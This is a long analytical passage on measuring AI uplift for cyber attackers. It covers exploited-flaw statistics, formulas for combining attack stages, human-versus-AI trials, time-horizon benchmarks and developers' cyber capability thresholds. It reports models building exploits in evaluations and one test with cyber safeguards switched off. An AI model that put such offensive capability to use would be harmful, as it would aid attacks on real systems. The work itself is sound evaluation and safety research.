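Yearly counts of zero-days used in attacks avoid the problem of measuring delays. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reports that Google observed 97 in 2023, over 50 percent more than in 2022, after a record 106 in 2021. *Move, Patch, Get Out the Way* (Sadowski and Charrier, 2023) gives Mandiant's separate counts of 81 for 2021 and 55 for 2022. AI could not yet build such exploits in those years, so the count varied this much without AI's help. A rise of 50 percent in one year would therefore not be enough to show that AI was responsible.

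The number of published flaws has risen much more sharply. Cornelißen reports in *100.000 CVEs* (2026) that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. The share that attackers exploit was reportedly steady at about 1.4 percent.

A steady share would not be reassuring, because the number of exploited flaws would have doubled along with the total. At 1.4 percent, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 flaws by mid-November, compared with the 884 VulnCheck counted for 2025. That estimate seems too high, because Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues, counted only 674 new listings in the first eight months of 2026. VulnCheck's figure for the first half of the year was also 1.4 percent, so the later figure may just repeat it, and the share by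 November may have been lower.

Over a longer period the share has clearly fallen, from 2.7 percent in the second half of 2023 to 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites figures from Cisco's security researchers showing that published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue rose 37 percent. Microsoft's October 2026 release contained 1,415 flaws, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June. Attackers were already exploiting one of the 1,415.

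This does not mean that flaws have become less dangerous. The number of published flaws is rising because AI searches add many minor ones and because more organisations can now issue official flaw numbers. Partly for that reason, Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. The number of flaws under attack is a better guide to harm than that ratio, and by CISA's count it rose by more than a third.

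VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the general rate. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent. Many of these flaws were new, so attackers may still exploit more of them. The figure doesn't show whether AI helps attackers, because it covers only flaws that AI helped to find, mostly for people who reported them. Attackers could also use AI to build exploits for flaws found without it, and the figure would not count those.

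### Known use of AI-built exploits

The most direct evidence would be attacks that used an AI-built exploit, but few well-documented cases exist. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes attackers using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware. In one investigation, malware used an AI tool on a victim's machine to look for passwords and similar secrets. None of the report's examples is an AI-built exploit, and Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches "were the direct result of AI".

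That was to be expected, since even the strongest models of February 2026 could barely build exploits. Mandiant's findings for 2025 are a useful baseline, but they don't cover what attackers did after better models arrived.

Such cases would be hard to identify. An investigator who recovers an exploit can see what it does, but usually not whether a person or a model wrote it. AI companies have a better chance because they can compare a customer's requests with an exploit that turns up later. But they can do this only for models that run on systems they monitor, and an attacker can run a downloaded model in private. So a lack of documented cases is weak evidence that attackers aren't using AI-built exploits.

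### How far laboratory speed has reached real attacks

By mid-2026, AI had probably made little difference to how quickly attackers exploited newly published flaws. The possible exception is a rise in attacks one to 31 days after publication, but growth in the number of published flaws could explain most of that rise. In laboratory tests, Mythos Preview was already building some N-day exploits within hours.

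Limited access explains part of this gap. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and a widely available model with a similar ExploitBench score was released between then and September. Most attackers therefore couldn't have used this ability during the months VulnCheck's data covers. The other stages explain some of the rest, since an attacker with a new exploit still needs victims and a reason to attack them.

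Evidence from the second half of the year is too limited for a firm judgement. The 37 percent rise in CISA's catalogue could reflect AI help, but it could also reflect a larger choice of flaws and better detection. The OpenEMR attacks were fast but selective. More than 100 flaws became public in November, but over 23 days the decoys recorded attacks on only eight flaws, two of them published earlier in the year. There were over 1,000 of these attacks, from 12 internet addresses. Even without AI, attackers could have exploited flaws of this kind within a day, as they did with several flaws in 2018 and 2019.

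Hard targets are a better place to look for an effect of AI. Attackers were slow to exploit the Fortinet flaw in 2023 because doing so took skill and persistence, which the newest models might supply. It would be useful to count how many memory-corruption flaws in well-defended products attackers exploit within 31 days of a fix, with the same waiting period for every month. If that number rose several times faster than the number of such fixes, the likely explanation would be AI rather than better detection.

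## Calculating uplift across all stages

Uplift is the difference between what attackers do with AI and what the same attackers would have done without it. It may be a higher success rate, a shorter time, a lower cost or more exploits per year. Records of real attacks show only what attackers did, not what they would have done without AI. A fair comparison keeps the target, the starting information and the budget the same. Project Glasswing, for example, brought both a better model and more money, so Epoch AI couldn't tell how much each had contributed.

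### Novices, experts and unattended AI

A novice would probably never finish a browser exploit without AI, so uplift for novices has to be measured as a difference in success rates. If none of 20 novices succeed alone and five of 20 succeed with AI, the uplift is 25 percentage points. Experts would finish many exploits without AI, so for them it matters more how much time and money AI saves and whether it lets them exploit targets they couldn't before.

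Most published tests measure what an AI can do unattended, working from an initial instruction without further guidance. Uplift also depends on what the user could do without the AI. Mythos Preview exploited eight of 21 Windows flaws on its own. A novice who could have exploited none would get an uplift of up to 38 percentage points. An expert team that could have exploited 12 would save some time, but would gain only those of the model's eight that the team would have missed.

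### Combining the stages

AI shortens some stages of an attack more than others. If stage $i$ takes a person $t_i$ days and AI makes it $s_i$ times faster, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{\sum_i t_i}{\sum_i t_i / s_i}$$

The numerator is the total human time, and the denominator is the time that remains with AI. The table applies the formula to 30 days of search and 22 days of development, which is BUSBY's median. The speed-ups in the table are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for BUSBY's kind of work.

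| Assumption | Search | Development | Other work | Total with AI | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development 20 times faster | 30 days | 1.1 days | None | 31.1 days | 52 / 31.1 = 1.7 |
| Search 5 times faster as well | 6 days | 1.1 days | None | 7.1 days | 52 / 7.1 = 7.3 |
| Same, plus ten days that AI doesn't shorten | 6 days | 1.1 days | 10 days | 17.1 days | 62 / 17.1 = 3.6 |

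In the first row, even instant development would give an overall speed-up of only 1.7, because the 30 days of search remain. In the last row, the ten extra days might be spent choosing targets and adapting the exploit to their machines. These ten days make up 16 percent of the work without AI and 58 percent with it. Instant development would raise the speed-up from 3.6 to only 3.9, while halving the ten days would raise it to 5.1.

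An attacker who starts from a vendor's patch skips most of the search, which is one reason why results for N-days look so dramatic. With only the 22 days of development to shorten, the overall speed-up is the full 20. It falls to 2.9 if the same ten days of other work follow. (The 22 days come from zero-days, and people who start from a patch probably need less.)

The results also depend on the human figures used. With BUSBY's mean development time of about 45 days instead of the median, the speed-up in the first row rises from 1.7 to 2.3. Failed searches matter more. If half of all human searches find nothing, each success takes 60 days of searching, and the total without AI is 82 days. If AI searches five times faster, the overall speed-up is 6.3 if it fails as often as humans do and 11.5 if it never fails. A study that reports AI's search speed but not its success rate therefore leaves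 out much of the uplift.

The formula assumes that each stage begins when the one before it ends. A team that searches for one flaw while exploiting another gets more done in the same number of calendar days, with or without AI.

### Running many copies at once

An attacker can also save days by running many copies of a model at once, but this doesn't save money. Suppose each run takes six hours, costs $250 and has a 20 percent chance of producing an exploit, and the attacker will pay for at most ten runs.

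| | One run at a time, stopping at the first success | Ten runs at once |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one exploit | 89% | 89% |
| Average time | 27 hours | 6 hours |
| Average cost | $1,100 | $2,500 |

Running the copies in parallel is more than four times as fast and costs more than twice as much. A speed-up from parallel runs therefore belongs in a calculation of calendar time, and cost needs a separate calculation.

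People can work in parallel too, but hiring ten more experts is much harder than running ten more copies of a model. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, argues that a state or group's ability to develop exploits will soon be limited more by the number of tokens it can process than by the number of hackers it employs. In Heelan's experiments, AI agents built over 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all six.

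Extra runs help much less when they all fail for the same reason. In the table, each run has a 20 percent chance of exploiting any given flaw. Suppose the model can never exploit half of the flaws and has a 40 percent chance per run on the others. The average is still 20 percent, but ten runs now succeed on only about 50 percent of flaws instead of 89 percent. Shi and colleagues found that models tend to repeat their failures, so the lower figure may be closer to what an attacker should expect. In that case, an attacker would gain little by paying for more runs but might gain a lot from a better model.

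### Comparing the cost of development

At Ablon and Bogart's rate of about $805 a day, the 15.73 working days in BUSBY's median development time cost about $12,700. Xiao and colleagues report AI charges averaging about $2,000 for each of Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits. The second figure is about one-sixth of the first, but the two differ in more than who did the work.

| Difference | People | AI | Effect on the comparison |
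|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Zero-days, with no patch to study | N-days, with the patch and a list of changed functions | Makes AI look cheaper |
| Staff time | Included | Left out | Makes AI look cheaper |
| Quality | Reliable enough to deliver to a customer | Worked on one version of Windows in a test | Makes AI look cheaper |
| Failed attempts | Left out | Probably included | Makes people look cheaper |
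| Prices | 2017 wages | 2026 AI charges | Makes people look cheaper |
| Targets | Dozens of products | The Windows kernel only | Unclear |

Staff time could affect the saving most. Xiao and colleagues gave the model a test machine that crashed as soon as a memory error occurred, along with scripts for compiling its code, running it and reporting the result. People had to build and check this setup, though they could reuse it for later patches. If each exploit also needs one day of an expert's time, the AI route costs about $2,800 and is 4.5 times cheaper. With five days, it costs about $6,000 and is only twice as cheap, and the saving disappears at about 13 days.

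Xiao and colleagues tested a model on 21 Windows patches covering two months. It built exploits for eight of them, and the charges came to $15,700. These results don't fully support their conclusion that a lone operator with no specialised expertise could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. The study also included no inexperienced operators, so it doesn't show how much of the result depended on the people who prepared the test.

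The cost of a whole project falls by a smaller factor than the cost of development, for the same reason that its length falls by a smaller factor than development time. A successful month of human searching costs about $17,300. Cutting development from $12,700 to $2,000 therefore lowers the total from about $29,900 to $19,300, a factor of only about 1.6. If some searches fail, the saving is a smaller share of the total.

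### Costing each stage of an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed doing this kind of accounting for whole attacks. They first chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and zero-day attacks, using records of real incidents and more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks. They then divided an attack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's goal, such as stealing data.

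The next step is to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for these in Mandiant's timelines of past attacks and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage is compared with the others. They then test AI on the bottlenecks and propose recording how long it takes compared with people, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. The last step combines these measurements into a score for how much a model could reduce the time, effort or knowledge an attack takes.

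They tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, using 50 unpublished challenges with a limit of 30 commands each. The model solved 11. It succeeded on 40 percent of the tasks about avoiding detection and similar skills, but only about 6 percent of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. Later models are far better at exploitation, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

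The method is still useful because it covers stages missing from exploit benchmarks. Its weak point is how it converts test results into costs. A model that solves 40 percent of tasks doesn't necessarily make a stage 40 percent cheaper. It might save almost nothing if an expert has to check every attempt, or nearly everything if failed attempts cost little and are easy to notice. To calculate the saving, researchers would need to know the cost of each attempt, the cost of checking it and what people would charge for the same task.

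Rodriguez and colleagues compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. A fixed basket would understate AI's effect, because attackers can switch to whatever has become cheaper. Suppose criminals carry out 90 phishing attacks a year at $5,000 each and ten N-day attacks at $20,000 each, for a total of $650,000. AI then cuts the cost of an N-day attack to $4,000 but doesn't change the cost of phishing. The same 100 attacks now cost $490,000, or 25 percent less. If the criminals switch entirely to N-days, 100 attacks cost $400,000, or 38 percent less. The basket therefore needs regular updates, as Rodriguez and colleagues intend.

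### Studies of people with and without AI

Trials that give AI to some people and not to others measure uplift directly. The most relevant is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which the UK's AISI commissioned from RAND. Two other studies tested defensive work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) covers administrators who manage the rules for who can log in to a company's systems, and *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) covers non-experts trying to recognise phishing emails and network intrusions. The training company Hack The Box also compared teams with and without AI in NeuroGrid, a hacking contest held in November 2025. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results.

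| Study | Comparison | Sample | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Random assignment, three multi-step attacks | 157 people, from novices to technical users | Completion of the easiest attack up 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical users |
| NeuroGrid | Contest with 36 challenges | 120 teams with AI, 958 without | 3.2 times the solve rate overall, 1.69 times among the top 5 percent |
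| *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* | Random assignment, managing login rules | Identity administrators | 48 percent more accurate, 43 percent faster |
| *Bridging Expertise Gaps* | Classifying emails and network activity | Non-experts | More accurate |

Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Half the participants could use models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

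AI may still have had an effect. If half of the 157 participants were novices, each group had about 39 of them. Suppose 30 percent finished without AI and 48 percent with it, a gap of 18 points like the one in the trial. With groups that small, the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to almost 40 points. The trial is therefore compatible with either no uplift or a large uplift for novices on easy attacks.

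Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical users were 1.4 times faster, but these differences could be due to chance. Counting only finishers could also hide part of the benefit. If AI helps weaker participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, their slow times raise the average for the AI group.

AI helped most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than improving their work at every step. Models refused some requests from half of the people who had AI, and 40 percent of those people needed at least three follow-up requests. An attacker using a model without such safeguards might get more help.

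Newer AI agents soon did better. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The participants had been given eight hours. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person only had to step in when a process got stuck.

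In at least one run, a model had an unfair advantage because it used progress that a different model had left on the target. But the contrast with the human trial is too large for that to explain. For these challenges, a novice who can install the software now gets almost the full benefit of unattended AI. The challenges had passive targets with no defenders, so we can infer little from them about well-defended systems.

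The NeuroGrid results are harder to interpret because the teams with AI may already have been stronger. In a Hack The Box contest in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, compared with 16 of the next 75. If stronger teams were also more likely to use AI at NeuroGrid, the ratio of 3.2 partly reflects skill. The ratio of 1.69 among the top 5 percent compares more similar teams and is probably closer to AI's true effect. The best AI teams worked three to four times faster, but the only team to solve all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI team solved 32.

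IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that less-skilled teams did worse with AI at NeuroGrid, while Aguirre and colleagues found signs that novices gained most. The tools were different, and an agent that a beginner sets up badly may be less useful than a chatbot. The sample size is also uncertain. Hack The Box's own briefing counts 156 teams with AI and 1,337 without, well above the numbers in the table, perhaps because it includes teams that registered but did little.

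The two defensive studies show that AI can help people with security work, but we can't tell from them how much it helps with exploits. If "43 percent faster" means 43 percent less time, the administrators worked about 1.75 times as fast with AI. That is far below the 20-fold speed-up assumed earlier for development, though the administrators had to check the agent's suggestions and make the decisions themselves.

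Other evidence has no control group. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on challenges from a national competition. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and concluded that the model would mainly help moderately skilled operators, and would help experts with narrow tasks. This conclusion is an expert judgement about how people would benefit, based on tests of the model.

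### A trial for new exploits

None of these studies measured how much AI helps people build new exploits for current software. A trial could measure this using patches that are newer than the models' training data and fix vulnerabilities with no public exploit. For example, 24 experienced exploit developers could each receive four patches and work on two with AI and two without, in random order, for up to 40 hours per patch. Some developers would work on each patch with AI and others without, so that differences in difficulty even out.

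This gives 48 attempts in each condition. At Ablon and Bogart's rate, the labour would cost at most about $386,000. The organisers would record when each person reached a proof of concept, partial control and a full exploit, and would test every exploit on a fresh machine. They would also run the model unattended on the same patches to see what the experts add.

The results have to include unfinished attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 40-hour limit, and 18 of the 48 attempts without AI succeed, the last at hour 36. With AI, 18 attempts have succeeded by hour 9, half of the attempts by hour 15 and 33 by hour 40. The attempts with AI reach 18 successes four times faster. The median time is 15 hours with AI and more than 40 without, so the speed-up at the median is at least 40/15, or about 2.7. It could be far higher, but measuring it would require a longer time limit.

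Someone who gives up after ten hours because a flaw looks hopeless has a worse chance of success than someone still working at that point, so it is safer to count that attempt as unfinished for the full 40 hours than to treat it as censored at ten.

Novices would need a separate trial, with the share who succeed as the main result. It would have to be larger, because if none of 20 novices succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, compared with about 3 percent if none of 100 did. A trial of searching for flaws would be even harder to design, since nobody knows in advance whether a program contains an exploitable one.

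### Time horizons

Many researchers avoid the expense of such trials by measuring a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a set success rate. They time experts on a range of tasks or estimate how long experts would need, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve such as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $P(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon at 50 percent success, and $k$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If $k$ is 1, a model with a three-hour horizon at 50 percent has a horizon of only 45 minutes at 80 percent. Horizons at different success rates are therefore not comparable.

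Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured AI models' offensive cyber capabilities using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded 50 percent of the time on tasks that take human experts about three hours, with a budget of two million tokens per task. This time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A larger token budget raised it to 10.5 hours, equivalent to about ten months of progress at that rate.

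AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures time horizons at 80 percent success and 2.5 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on this measure. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

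AISI can't give precise horizons for those two models because its tasks are too easy for them. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It has few human timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

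The way human times are estimated can also change a horizon substantially. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) recounts that a mid-2025 forerunner of the Lyptus study found the best models had a six-minute horizon at 50 percent, doubling about every five months. At that pace, reaching three hours would take about five doublings, or two years, yet models with that horizon appeared less than a year later. Much of the difference probably came from the method. The earlier study, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), based many of its human times on the fastest team in a contest, which makes tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert.

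A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long they take the model, so it doesn't measure uplift and can't serve as a speed-up in the formula for combining stages. A model with a three-hour horizon might finish a three-hour task in five minutes or five hours. The horizon also doesn't show what a particular attacker could have done without the model.

Models can do jobs longer than AISI's longest task, which takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview was already building Windows and Firefox exploits, a kind of work that has often taken experts weeks. Yet extending AISI's trend of 4.7 months per doubling from 12 hours to BUSBY's median development time of about 126 working hours would suggest that models need another 16 months to handle jobs that long.

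Longer and harder tests help with this problem. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so this result is close to the uplift for a novice with the same access who couldn't have attacked the network alone. Calculating the uplift for experts would require timing them on the same network with and without AI.

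## Setting a capability threshold from the baselines

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer has committed to stronger safeguards, such as refusing more requests, vetting users or protecting the model from theft. To set one, the developer must decide how much help for attackers is too much and find a test of whether a model gives that much. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, acknowledged in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be hard.

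### The published thresholds

The table covers OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It also covers the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as presented in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI models, based the example mainly on the code.

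| Threshold | What the model can do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | "Existing" bottlenecks, with no date |
| OpenAI, Critical | Build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Nothing stated |
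| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic's policy | No cyber threshold | None |
| EU code | Developers define their own tiers for cyber offence | The developer's choice |
| METR's example tier | Solve, half the time, offensive tasks that take a median expert eight hours | The cost of human experts |

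OpenAI ties its capability levels to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version had committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The July version's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence separately in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models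 into tiers. It published the framework to comply with a California law.

OpenAI published a similar legal document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its public summary under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision of the Preparedness Framework too, but OpenAI was still applying the 2025 wording in September. Google DeepMind's April revision added lower, "tracked" levels for some other risks but not for cyber.

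### Baselines and undefined terms

OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if people couldn't cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with tools from about 2021. Its biology threshold includes that date, but its cyber thresholds don't, so "existing bottlenecks" could mean those of 2021 or those of today, when attackers may already have a capable model. A new model that builds exploits in a day would remove a bottleneck by the 2021 baseline, but perhaps not by today's.

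OpenAI doesn't define "hardened" either. Google Project Zero exploited a Pixel 10 in less than a day. The phone counts as hardened if the word describes the product, but it hardly counts if the word describes the defences that the exploit had to overcome, because there were few of them.

OpenAI described High more plainly in a post about cyber resilience. A model reaches it if it can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The first criterion is close to the definition of Critical. The main difference is that a Critical model can develop such exploits for "many" critical systems without human intervention, but OpenAI doesn't say how many that is or how to test whether a model can do it on its own.

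*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold as vague and too dependent on automation. AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates an attack. The second half of the description partly addresses this, because a model that only assists attackers would count as High under the plainer wording. However, OpenAI's formal commitment still uses the older wording.

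Google DeepMind's threshold is about uplift, so it doesn't have this gap, but it gives no figure for "sufficient" uplift or "severe" harm. A review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

The numbers in METR's example tier, from an August 2025 draft, quickly became outdated. Within a year, Mythos Preview was reliably solving AISI's tasks of the tier's length, eight hours. The tier also doesn't specify a token budget, which can determine whether a model reaches eight hours. Lyptus Research measured a three-hour horizon for leading models in early 2026, but it rose to 10.5 hours with more tokens.

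### Which models crossed, and on what evidence

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High and said OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

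Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. It might have seen the benchmark's flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less, and one of its exploit chains used two zero-days it found during the test. In expert-led assessments, it built a chain that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On a hardened operating system, it combined several new flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

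This is strong evidence that Astra can build zero-day exploits for well-defended software. The evidence for "many" critical systems is thinner, because OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system. The announcement didn't include the number of targets OpenAI tried, the cost of each attempt or how much the experts guided the model. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. It also had good reason to decide early, since wrongly clearing a Critical model could do far more harm than wrongly restricting a High one.

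A mistaken restriction still delays training and uses computing power. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. It estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored work. The 2025 framework had not specified the Critical safeguards, so OpenAI had to work them out when a model was already close to the threshold.

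Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview even though its main policy had no cyber threshold. A developer can therefore act without one, but outsiders then have no stated rule to check the decision against.

### Building a measurable threshold

The Frontier Model Forum recommends starting from a detailed scenario and looking for the bottlenecks where AI would help most. For example, the scenario might be a criminal group that has no exploit developers and wants to attack companies before they install the latest operating system updates. The group's bottleneck would be building the exploit.

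The threshold should first define its target class, for example by specifying "hardened operating system" as the kernel of a current desktop system with its default mitigations on. Testers could still pick easy flaws, so the test should include every kernel flaw that the vendor patches in a set period, or a random sample of them.

The model should start with the information the criminals would have, which is the vendor's patch and advisory but no public exploit. The patches have to be newer than the model's training data. The operator should be a programmer who has never written an exploit and who may restart the model or tell it to continue.

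Human costs can supply the budget. BUSBY's median development time represents about $12,700 of labour. If the model succeeds on half of its targets, a limit of $6,000 per target means at most $12,000 per exploit, slightly less than the human figure. (Neither amount includes the time of whoever sets up the tests.)

An attacker who develops an exploit within a seven-day limit would still find many victims, because the median patch gap for flaws under attack is 87 days. The limit also allows a rough comparison with experts, since about 31 percent of BUSBY's finished exploits were ready within a week, or 27 percent if the entries that stopped at a proof of concept count as failures.

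The success rate is the hardest number to justify. At 50 percent, a median time exists and the model can be compared with people directly. But these criminals don't need any particular flaw. If a model succeeds on only 10 percent of patches and they try ten, their chance of at least one exploit is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

assuming that the attempts are independent. For this group a 10 percent threshold would be easier to defend. A threshold of 50 percent suits an attacker who needs one specific flaw to work.

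The last element is a comparison group of similar programmers who get the same patches, time and ordinary tools, but no AI model. If many of them succeed, the tasks are too easy to show uplift.

A model crosses the threshold if inexperienced programmers can use it to exploit at least 50 percent of newly patched kernel flaws, starting from the fix, within seven days and $6,000 per flaw, and if no more than 10 percent of similar programmers succeed without it. Each of these numbers is debatable, but stating them lets people identify which ones they dispute.

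### Eight successes in 21 attempts

Mythos Preview exploited eight of 21 Windows kernel patches, or 38 percent. That looks like a model below the 50 percent threshold, but another 21 patches could easily have given a different result. A standard way to calculate the plausible range is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

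where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of tasks, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With $\hat p = 8/21$ and $n = 21$, it runs from about 21 to 59 percent. The true rate could be on either side of 50 percent, so the test can't settle the question.

With 21 patches, six or fewer successes would put the whole interval below 50 percent, and 15 or more would put it above. With seven to 14, the interval would include 50 percent. Adding the Firefox results mixes two kinds of target and gives 16 successes in 39, with an interval of 27 to 57 percent, which still includes 50.

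If the model kept succeeding 38 percent of the time, a larger test of about 70 patches would give a confidence interval that excluded 50 percent. To have a four-in-five chance of getting that result, the test would need about 140 patches. The Windows study cost between $850 and just under $6,000 per patch, depending on whether the reported charges include failed runs, so 140 patches would cost between about $120,000 and $840,000. A large developer could afford that, though finding enough recent kernel patches might take longer than running the model.

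The same 21 results do show that a 10 percent threshold has been crossed, because the bottom of the interval is twice that high. A developer that can't run a large test could choose a threshold for which a small test is enough.

A threshold also needs a rule for inconclusive results. When OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, it tightened security before it had a final answer. Under a similar rule, Mythos Preview would count as having crossed the 50 percent threshold until a larger test showed otherwise. A developer that waits for proof of crossing would treat the same result as below the threshold, and would have a reason to keep its tests small.

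The interval covers only chance variation between patches. The Windows study had no inexperienced operators and no comparison group, so even with more patches it couldn't have shown whether the rest of the threshold was met.

### Safety margins

A test usually understates what attackers will eventually get from a model, because they may write better instructions, spend more or use software that doesn't exist yet. Developers therefore need an alert level below the threshold. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach the real threshold before the next full assessment.

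Removing the cost limit in Shi and colleagues' search test multiplied Opus 4.6's success rate by 1.67. If a larger budget helped exploit building by the same factor, a model that scored 30 percent under a tight budget could reach 50 percent under a generous one. The alert level would then be 30 percent, and Mythos Preview's 38 percent would exceed it.

Margins for later models depend on how often the developer tests. METR's example calls for a full assessment of the most capable models at least every six months. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they grow by a factor of $2^{6/4.7}$, or about 2.4, between assessments. The larger token budget in Lyptus Research's study added a factor of 3.5. For an eight-hour threshold, the alert level would be

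$$\frac{8}{2.4 \times 3.5} \approx 0.95 \text{ hours}$$

Even an alert at one hour might have left too small a margin before the eight-hour threshold in spring 2026, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend that the 2.4 figure is based on.

Developers have found margins hard to apply. In an October 2024 review, included in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as taking the best of several attempts. Its policy at the time also called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but in one area it hadn't designed its tests to establish one. Anthropic couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence using its methods, so it relied on rough predictions.

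A wide margin also causes false alarms. Google DeepMind therefore treats an alert as the start of a closer analysis. If the model turns out to be far from the threshold and the risk is acceptable, the company can move the alert level.

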